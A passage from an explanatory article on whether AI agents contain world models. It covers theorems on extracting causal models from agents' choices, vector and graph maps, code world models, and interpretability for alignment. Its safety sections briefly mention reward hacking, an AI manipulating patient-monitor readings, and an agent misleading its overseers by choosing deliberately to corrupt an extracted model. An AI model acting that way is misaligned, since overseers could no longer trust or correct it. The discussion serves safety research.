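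The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a sailor scores 1 for staying in harbour during a storm or sailing in calm weather, and 0 otherwise. We want to find p, the probability of a storm after an intervention that sets the air pressure to low. We tell the sailor that somebody has either set the pressure to low, with probability q, or forced the weather to be calm. The chance of a storm is then qp, so the sailor should stay in harbour once qp exceeds 0.5. If the sailor switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

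For high pressure, we mix the intervention with a forced storm instead, so the chance of a storm is qp + (1 − q). If the sailor switches at q = 0.556, then p is 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so pressure affects storms. We can repeat the test by moving the barometer's needle by hand. A sailor who understands barometers will switch at the same q whether the needle points to high or low, which shows that the barometer doesn't cause storms. To separate direct causes from indirect ones, the full proof fixes every variable except one and works backwards from the score.

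Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To assess risks correctly without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

The theorem is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions already carry information about their effects. It also implies that if the training data fit several causal graphs, as in the fertiliser example, no training method can guarantee an agent that decides well under interventions without further assumptions. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to agents whose actions affect the environment.

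### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent, over all goals up to a certain length.

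The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability to within a known error. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: in 10 pushes, the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot has to turn left first if it is aiming for "at most k" and right if it is aiming for "more than k", so its first action reveals its choice. It can take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes. These are its chances of success:

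| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible robot chooses "more than k" for k up to 2 and switches to "at most k" at 3. It would switch there only if the door's probability were between about 0.26 and 0.35. The procedure estimates the probability as (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

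A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it must succeed at least 60% as often as the best possible robot. It could then choose "at most 2", because 38% is more than 60% of 62%, but it could not choose "at most 1". For a transition probability P and goals of up to n steps, the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

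A goal of ten pushes has 21 steps, one for the first turn and two for each push (going to the door and getting a particular result). For the sticky door and a perfect robot, the bound is 0.145 with ten pushes and 0.0145 with 1,000. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 would still have a bound of 0.046 for 1,000 pushes, so even rare success at very long goals requires accurate knowledge.

Agents with short goals don't need to know about rare transitions. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the best choice in 10 pushes would be "at most 0" from the start, and the procedure would estimate the probability as zero.

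Short-sighted agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at reaching goals in a single step, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same chance of success, whatever that chance was.

### Testing the extraction procedure

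Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. These are some of the average errors in the extracted probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
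| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's error bound didn't apply to them, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 hardly improved accuracy, probably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. An agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each action in each state only about five times on average.

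However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it. The extraction procedure used only their choices, but the experiment can't show that an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

### Why changed environments require more causal knowledge

Unlike the 2025 theorem, the 2024 theorem recovers causal arrows between variables that change at the same time. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination of next values, which is all an agent needs to plan for any goal. But almost any such set of probabilities is consistent with either an arrow from X to Y or one from Y to X.

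In the room with the heating dial and the frosted window, an agent that can only turn the dial doesn't need to know whether the radiator or a separate wire clears the frost. An agent that met the standard of the 2024 theorem would need to know this, because it would also have to decide well after somebody heated the radiator with a blowtorch.

Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues do not determine exactly how much causal knowledge new goals require.

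### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents whose choices can vary randomly. The procedure then finds the k at which "at most k" becomes the agent's more frequent choice. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would give no information about the door.

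Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. "At most 3 openings in 10 pushes" covers 176 different sequences of results, but a goal can instead offer a choice between just two, such as "the door opens once" and "the door stays shut k times in a row". The sticky door opens with probability 0.3, stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.343, and stays shut four times in a row with probability 0.240. The best robot therefore switches to "opens once" at k = 4, which places the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than the original bound.

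The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only has to work out in advance which outcome is more likely. The goals refer to the true states of the world, so the robot can succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the theorem fails if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, and might also fail if slow agents were penalized.

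### What an agent has to remember

In the theorems so far, the agent receives a description of its goal or of the change to its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) covers agents that have to discover the change themselves. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent that reaches that state must have a different memory in each environment.

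They tested this in a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in some episodes. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, less than the 50% expected from picking a direction at random. An agent that received its last few observations and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and recurrent agents succeeded 75% to 78% of the time. On the first visit to the fork, a linear probe could not predict from any agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried one direction and returned, the probe was at least 97% accurate.

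A second theorem states that the effects of actions can be decoded from memory if the memory predicts the values of certain test goals. These values are themselves predictions about the next state, so the assumption is close to the conclusion. In the experiment, a decoder using one recurrent agent's memory predicted the next state at the fork with a 17% error rate, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state.

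### What it means for an agent to contain a model

The proofs show that someone who knows an agent's policy can work out a model of its environment, but they don't establish where that model is or what form it takes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use it for planning.

A lookup table could satisfy the theorem's conditions for the sticky door by listing "more than k" for k up to 2 and "at most k" from 3 onwards. An observer could work out the door's approximate probability from the table, although the table doesn't store it. Such a table isn't a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. A table covering every goal would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. A compact network that reaches them all probably has to compute its choices from something like the probabilities, but this is a practical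 judgement and not part of the proof.

Richens and colleagues argue that the model must be in the activations because these determine the policy. But the extraction procedure combines an agent's responses to many goals, and the activations for any one goal might encode little more than the response to that goal. So the theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe will find the transition probabilities. A probe may also find knowledge that the procedure misses, for example in an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly. One clear advantage of the procedure over a probe is that it isn't trained, so it can't learn the map itself.

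### Whether real agents are competent enough

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the competence assumed by the 2025 theorem is unrealistic. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and chooses each action from its goal and current state alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some longer goal. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the 2025 theorem sets a maximum goal length and allows agents to remember what they have done, which goals with several steps often require. Its proof also uses only a small set of goals for each transition.

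The practical point is stronger. A web agent may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and have a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. The taxi network that found shortest paths but failed after detours had this kind of narrow competence. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 occurrences in n tries, and guarantee an error of at most

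1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For a perfect agent and 10 tries, this bound is 0.045, compared with 0.145 from the general 2025 bound. For an imperfect agent, the second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows, so the 2025 bound is eventually better. The test also requires the true probability for comparison, so it can certify that an agent knows a particular part of the world, but it can't reveal a part that the tester doesn't already understand.

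### Possible uses in AI safety

Both original papers propose using extracted models to make AI systems safer. Formal definitions of harm, intent and deception require a causal model of the environment, which is hard to obtain. Richens and Everitt suggest extracting one from an agent that already copes well with changes. Richens and colleagues suggest using the extracted model to check an agent's plans before it carries them out, because they worry that agents will become capable in environments that people can't model. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at goals that take many steps, and they expect problems such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored) to matter most for those goals.

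Nobody has yet shown that this procedure is feasible for a large system. Even the test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each of which takes several questions. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable algorithms. The procedure also depends on the agent trying to reach the goals it receives. It is least reliable for an agent that wants to mislead its overseers, because such an agent could give them a false model by deliberately choosing the less likely option.

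## Explicit maps and graphs in neurosymbolic systems

Some researchers build systems that store a map or causal graph in explicit symbols, so people and programs can examine the model directly instead of inferring it from an agent's choices.

In a neurosymbolic system, learned networks and symbols work together. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet), which covers research from 2020 to mid-2026, sets two conditions. The system must contain a symbolic structure with defined operations, such as a graph that a program can search, a set of logical rules or runnable code. Those operations must take part in training or inference. This definition excludes chatbots that look things up on the web. It also excludes models that reason in ordinary sentences, unless they produce something that a separate program can run or check.

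### For and against explicit symbols

Explicit maps are attractive mainly because people can edit them, as with the closed library road, and ordinary programs can search them exactly. A network like the Manhattan one, whose intersection vectors overlap, has no single link to delete, and its map may be accurate in some situations but not others.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, makes a similar case for world models written as code. Such a program gives the same result every time, and people can inspect it, replay it and verify it separately from the network that wrote it. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that a useful world model should not only generate plausible observations but also represent the properties of things and how they affect one another.

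The argument against explicit symbols is that somebody has to choose them, and may choose badly. *CausalWM* (2026) describes a robot world model that uses a fixed set of physical variables, and acknowledges that this set may miss part of the causal structure in more complex environments. Learned models avoid this choice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts what an agent will observe next in seven domains, including phone screens, web searches and software engineering. It learns from recorded interactions, so nobody has to write rules for each domain.

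### Extracting a graph from a transformer

One way to get both advantages is to let a network learn from raw experience and then convert what it learned into a graph. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random walks through a room of 15×20 places. The room had only four colours, and one 4×4 patch appeared twice. The transformers learned to predict the next colour from the colours and moves so far.

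Their modified transformer has a bottleneck. After each observation, it replaces its output vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned vectors, called codes. A small network then predicts the next colour using only this code and the next move, so the code must contain all the past information needed for the prediction. After training, the researchers count how often each move leads from one code to another and discard the rare transitions. The remaining transitions form a graph with codes as nodes and moves as links, much like a clone-structured causal graph. An ordinary shortest-path program then uses this graph for planning.

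For each test, the researchers took a new walk of 400 steps and asked for a route between two places on it. The walk itself already contained a route of 300 moves, so they counted how often each model found a shorter one that really led to the goal:

| Model | Next colour correct | Shorter route found | Length of those routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times the shortest |
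| Bottleneck, predicting one step ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% | The shortest |
| Bottleneck, predicting three steps ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% | The shortest |

The ordinary transformer can predict the result of a given series of moves, but it has no list of places and links to search. Dedieu and colleagues therefore used it to simulate 100 random walks and looked for any that reached the goal. The shortest routes averaged about 11 moves, and with four directions to choose from at each move, there are more than four million possible series of that length. It is also hard to determine from the transformer's predictions when a simulated walk has reached the goal, because many other places have the same colour. A search of the graph only has to consider each of the room's 300 places once.

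The experiment shows that a graph makes the knowledge much easier to use, but it doesn't prove that the ordinary transformer lacked a map. That transformer predicted colours just as accurately, and a probe might have found the walker's position in its activations. It also had no training in finding routes, unlike the Manhattan transformer that learned to find shortest paths.

The bottleneck helped only when the network had to predict more than the next colour. Suppose the places in a corridor are, from west to east, green, red, blue, red, white, red, blue, red and yellow. Both blue places have red on either side, so a network that predicts one step ahead can give them the same code. The merged blue node then has links to both halves of the corridor, and a path-finder would plan a four-move route from green to yellow, when the real distance is eight moves. Predicting two steps ahead separates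 the blue places, because two moves west of one is green and two moves west of the other is white. Vafa and colleagues' tests on the taxi networks also relied on the fact that longer sequences can distinguish states that look the same one step ahead.

The graph also let the researchers add new requirements without retraining the network. When they asked for routes that avoided a randomly chosen colour where possible, the path-finder succeeded just as often, and the average route grew from 10.7 to 13.1 moves.

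After training on more than 5,000 smaller rooms, the network could build an accurate graph of a room it had never seen. However, the same sets of places shared a colour in every room, so new rooms differed only in which colours those sets had. The method accepts only categories as input, so the researchers first sorted the camera images from a simulated 3D environment into 128 types. Training with one bottleneck failed in this environment, so they used four in parallel. The four codes were nearly copies of one another, so they didn't split the position into simpler parts such as row and column.

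### Encoding symbols and positions as vectors

A system can also keep the map as vectors but define operations that let the vectors work like symbols. *Symbols, Dynamics, and Maps*, a 2025 thesis from the University of Waterloo, does this with spatial semantic pointers. These are vectors that represent continuous quantities, such as positions, and can be bound to vectors for objects.

In the usual formulation, each vector amounts to a list of angles. The vector S(x) for position x has the angles ω₁x, ω₂x and so on, with a different rotation speed ω for each entry, while each object has its own list of random angles. Binding an object to a position, written ⊛, adds the two lists. To store several bound pairs together, the network treats each angle as a point on a circle and adds up the points. A map with a tree T at position 2 and a rock R at position 5 is then

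M = T ⊛ S(2) + R ⊛ S(5)

To find out what is at position 2, the network subtracts the angles of S(2) from every term, which leaves

T + R ⊛ S(3)

The first term is the tree. The second resembles neither object, so it acts as noise, and this noise increases as more objects are added to the map. With 1,000 angles and 20 objects spread well apart, the correct object gets a match score of about 1 and the others typically score within 0.1 of zero. Subtracting the tree's angles instead gives the tree's position.

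Binding also represents movement, since S(2) ⊛ S(3) = S(5). This is path integration by adding angles, as in MapFormer. The thesis implements it in networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses as real neurons do. It also presents a system that estimates its position while building a map of which objects are where.

A group that includes Wolfgang Maass uses vectors to plan. Their method builds on the cognitive map learner, which Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, introduced. The learner gives each state a vector s and each action a vector v, and adjusts them until

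s(next) ≈ s(now) + v(action)

It also learns a matrix W that maps a change of state back to the action that caused it. To get from state s to a goal s\*, the learner computes W(s\* − s), which gives every action a score, and takes the available action with the highest score. On an open floor, a goal three metres east and one metre north would give "east" a score of about 3 and "north" about 1, so the learner would go east first.

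In *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues turned this into a way of imagining whole routes. Their network adds the chosen action's vector to its current state, without acting, and continues from there. Random noise in the scores produces a different route each time. On a random graph of 32 nodes, most routes were as short as possible when the noise was low. On larger graphs, the routes were somewhat longer than those from three exact search algorithms, but the network visited far fewer nodes and didn't have to replan when the goal changed.

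The network could also solve unseen puzzles in which it had to take a silhouette apart by removing building blocks. After training on correct solutions with five blocks, it solved puzzles with eight almost every time. Reversing the vectors for removing blocks let it add them without further training.

Because the method depends on a sense of direction, a U-shaped wall between the agent and its goal can trap the agent. The noise needed to escape may make its routes unstable, whereas searching a transition graph would find a way around the wall. The method is also a borderline case under Mättas and colleagues' definition, because its map consists of vectors rather than a graph or rules that a separate program could check.

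### World models written as code

A language model can also write a world model as a computer program. In WorldCoder, a 2024 system described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes Python code that represents the state of the world, the effect of each action and the reward. The agent plans by running this code, which takes much less computation than using a large network to predict every step. When the predictions don't match what happened, the language model repairs the program.

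WorldCoder tries to find one program that explains everything, which becomes difficult in a complicated world. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small programs instead, each expressing one rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system works in a loop:

1. A language model receives short excerpts from a recorded game and writes small programs that would explain them.
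2. The system turns each program's prediction into probabilities, with most of the weight on the predicted value. A program that has no opinion about something treats all its values as equally likely.
3. It fits a weight θᵢ to each program i, so that the combined predictions match the recording as well as possible.
4. It deletes programs with low weights, and repeats the process as new experience arrives.

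The combined probability of an outcome o is proportional to the product

Π pᵢ(o)^θᵢ

Suppose a player can move left, stay still or move right. One program predicts that pressing "left" moves the player left, and assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another predicts that a player touching a wall stays still, and assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the programs have weights of 1 and 2, raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results for each outcome gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. The player therefore stays still with a probability of 0.064/0.073, or 88%. Away from walls, the second program makes no prediction, so the player moves left with a probability of 0.8.

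Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, then at most 3,000 steps of its own. They compared it with WorldCoder and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no world model. The Pong scores are winning margins, where −21 is the worst possible:

| Method | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Reached the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
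|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | No |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | No |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | Yes |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | No |

PoE-World learned the most from little experience. It still lost at *Pong*, where PPO eventually did far better. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PoE-World reached the key in five of nine attempts. WorldCoder's program for this game had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly freely and included bullets that aren't in the game. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines and correctly represented platforms and ladders.

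The system needs an object detector because it doesn't learn from pixels. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested it on only two games because they had to correct the detector by hand for each one. They also point out that neural networks can split knowledge into small parts too, and that programs don't always do so.

Accurate short-term predictions don't guarantee that a program is useful for planning. PoE-World includes rules that exclude physically impossible scenes. Removing these rules reduced its successes in *Montezuma's Revenge* from five of nine attempts to two, but the share of frames it predicted exactly fell only from 31% to 30%.

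A program can also fit the data but describe the wrong mechanism. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested earlier code-writing methods on a robot arm with two joints, using three language models. The recorded state included both the joint angles and the position of the fingertip. Every program moved the fingertip directly, as if it were a free-floating point, although its position depends on the joints. Such programs often predict a single step well, but over many steps they could move the fingertip somewhere the arm can't reach. As a remedy, the paper proposes having the language model first write general physics solvers and debug them on simple problems.

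Other recent systems make revision more systematic. In *Memento 3* (2026), the agent keeps its hypotheses in a plain-language rulebook and translates them into code. In one example, the agent assumed that an action mirrors a badge, saw a change that contradicted this, and rewrote the rule to say that the action rotates the badge clockwise. The system then checks the new code against the rulebook and everything observed so far. The robot agents in *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) write a separate small world model for each task and try out skills in it first, so they don't waste real attempts on skills that fail in the model.

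In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a virtual world in a program, and a video network turns that state into realistic images. The program can be simple because it doesn't have to describe what anything looks like.

### Supplying agents with causal graphs

These programs represent the effects of an agent's actions, but an agent may also have records of other people's actions, which can mislead it about causes. Suppose a shop's records show that orders marked as paid usually ship the next day. This may be because staff take payment only for items in stock. An agent that marks an order as paid and expects it to ship will be wrong when the item is out of stock.

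Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that more records of this kind can't fix the problem. In a simple linear system, a model trained on the records has an extra squared error of

γ²m²

when the agent acts. Here γ is the strength of the hidden cause's effect, and m is the gap between its expected value when the agent acts and its expected value in matching records. The advantage of a causal model shrinks if the recorded actions already reveal the hidden cause.

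CausalCompose treats the agent's environment as a set of modules, such as payment and shipping. It records what each module does and what changes in the others, and adds an arrow between two modules when one repeatedly responds to the other in the same way and after a consistent delay. According to the paper, if each trial has a 48% chance of revealing an arrow, 12 trials per arrow give at least a 95% chance of finding all the arrows in a graph that has 14. If the chance per trial is 13.5%, the same guarantee takes 42 trials per arrow. The guarantee does not cover false arrows.

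The agent can use the finished graph to check an action's prerequisites, predict its effects, block it if necessary and verify the result. Compared with using a model of event sequences, this approach raised scores from 33.3 to 54.9 on retail tasks and from 37.3 to 49.6 in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, scores rose only from 14.8 to 17.7. These gains reflect both the graph and the extra checks, so the separate contribution of the causal information can't be determined from them.

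An earlier version of the study suggests that having the correct graph isn't enough. Agents with structured tools could use its arrows directly, but agents in dialogues and stories often ignored a plain list of arrows until a short instruction drew attention to them. Most of these results came from single runs, and the researchers had drawn the correct graphs themselves. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports a related problem with agents that could consult a world model before acting, for example in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

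### Reading an AI's world model

Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, hope that a readable world model would let people check what an AI knows. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this ability would be enough for alignment even if the AI's goals and plans stayed hidden.

The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want. A hospital wants healthy patients, for example, but good readings on a monitor are easier to reward in training, and an AI might learn to manipulate the readings. If designers could find the concept of a healthy patient in the AI's world model, they could train the AI to pursue that instead. They could also discard the AI's decision-maker, along with any unwanted goals it had acquired, and train a new one on top of the world model.

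The essay gives two reasons to think such a model would be readable. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world favours certain concepts, so different learners, including people, will arrive at much the same ones. The second is that many parts of an AI would need information from the world model, so the model should have a consistent format. Someone who decoded that format could then read the whole model instead of interpreting it one feature at a time.

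The essay acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there but didn't mention it when writing about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned the tower. The essay suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified world model, or that one may appear only in more capable systems.

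Even a faithful extraction might be too large to read. PoE-World needed more than 4,000 lines for a single Atari game, and an extraction from a general-purpose AI would have to cover far more. People could use programs to search the model instead of reading every line, as the path-finder searched Dedieu and colleagues' graph, but this would work only for questions they could express in the model's terms.

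An explicit world model might use concepts that people don't recognise. Dedieu and colleagues could draw their extracted graph as a room because they knew which place each code stood for. Without that knowledge, the nodes would be numbered points joined by moves. The essay replies that the AI's own quick rules of thumb have to draw on the world model, and that they couldn't use an incomprehensible one either. But those rules need only a consistent format, which could still contain concepts that no person would recognise.

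A readable model of an AI might also be wrong. The robot-arm programs were easy to read and often predicted the next step correctly, but they misdescribed how the arm works. Similarly, a readable copy of an AI's knowledge could match the AI's behaviour in every test and still differ from what the AI relies on in an unfamiliar situation.
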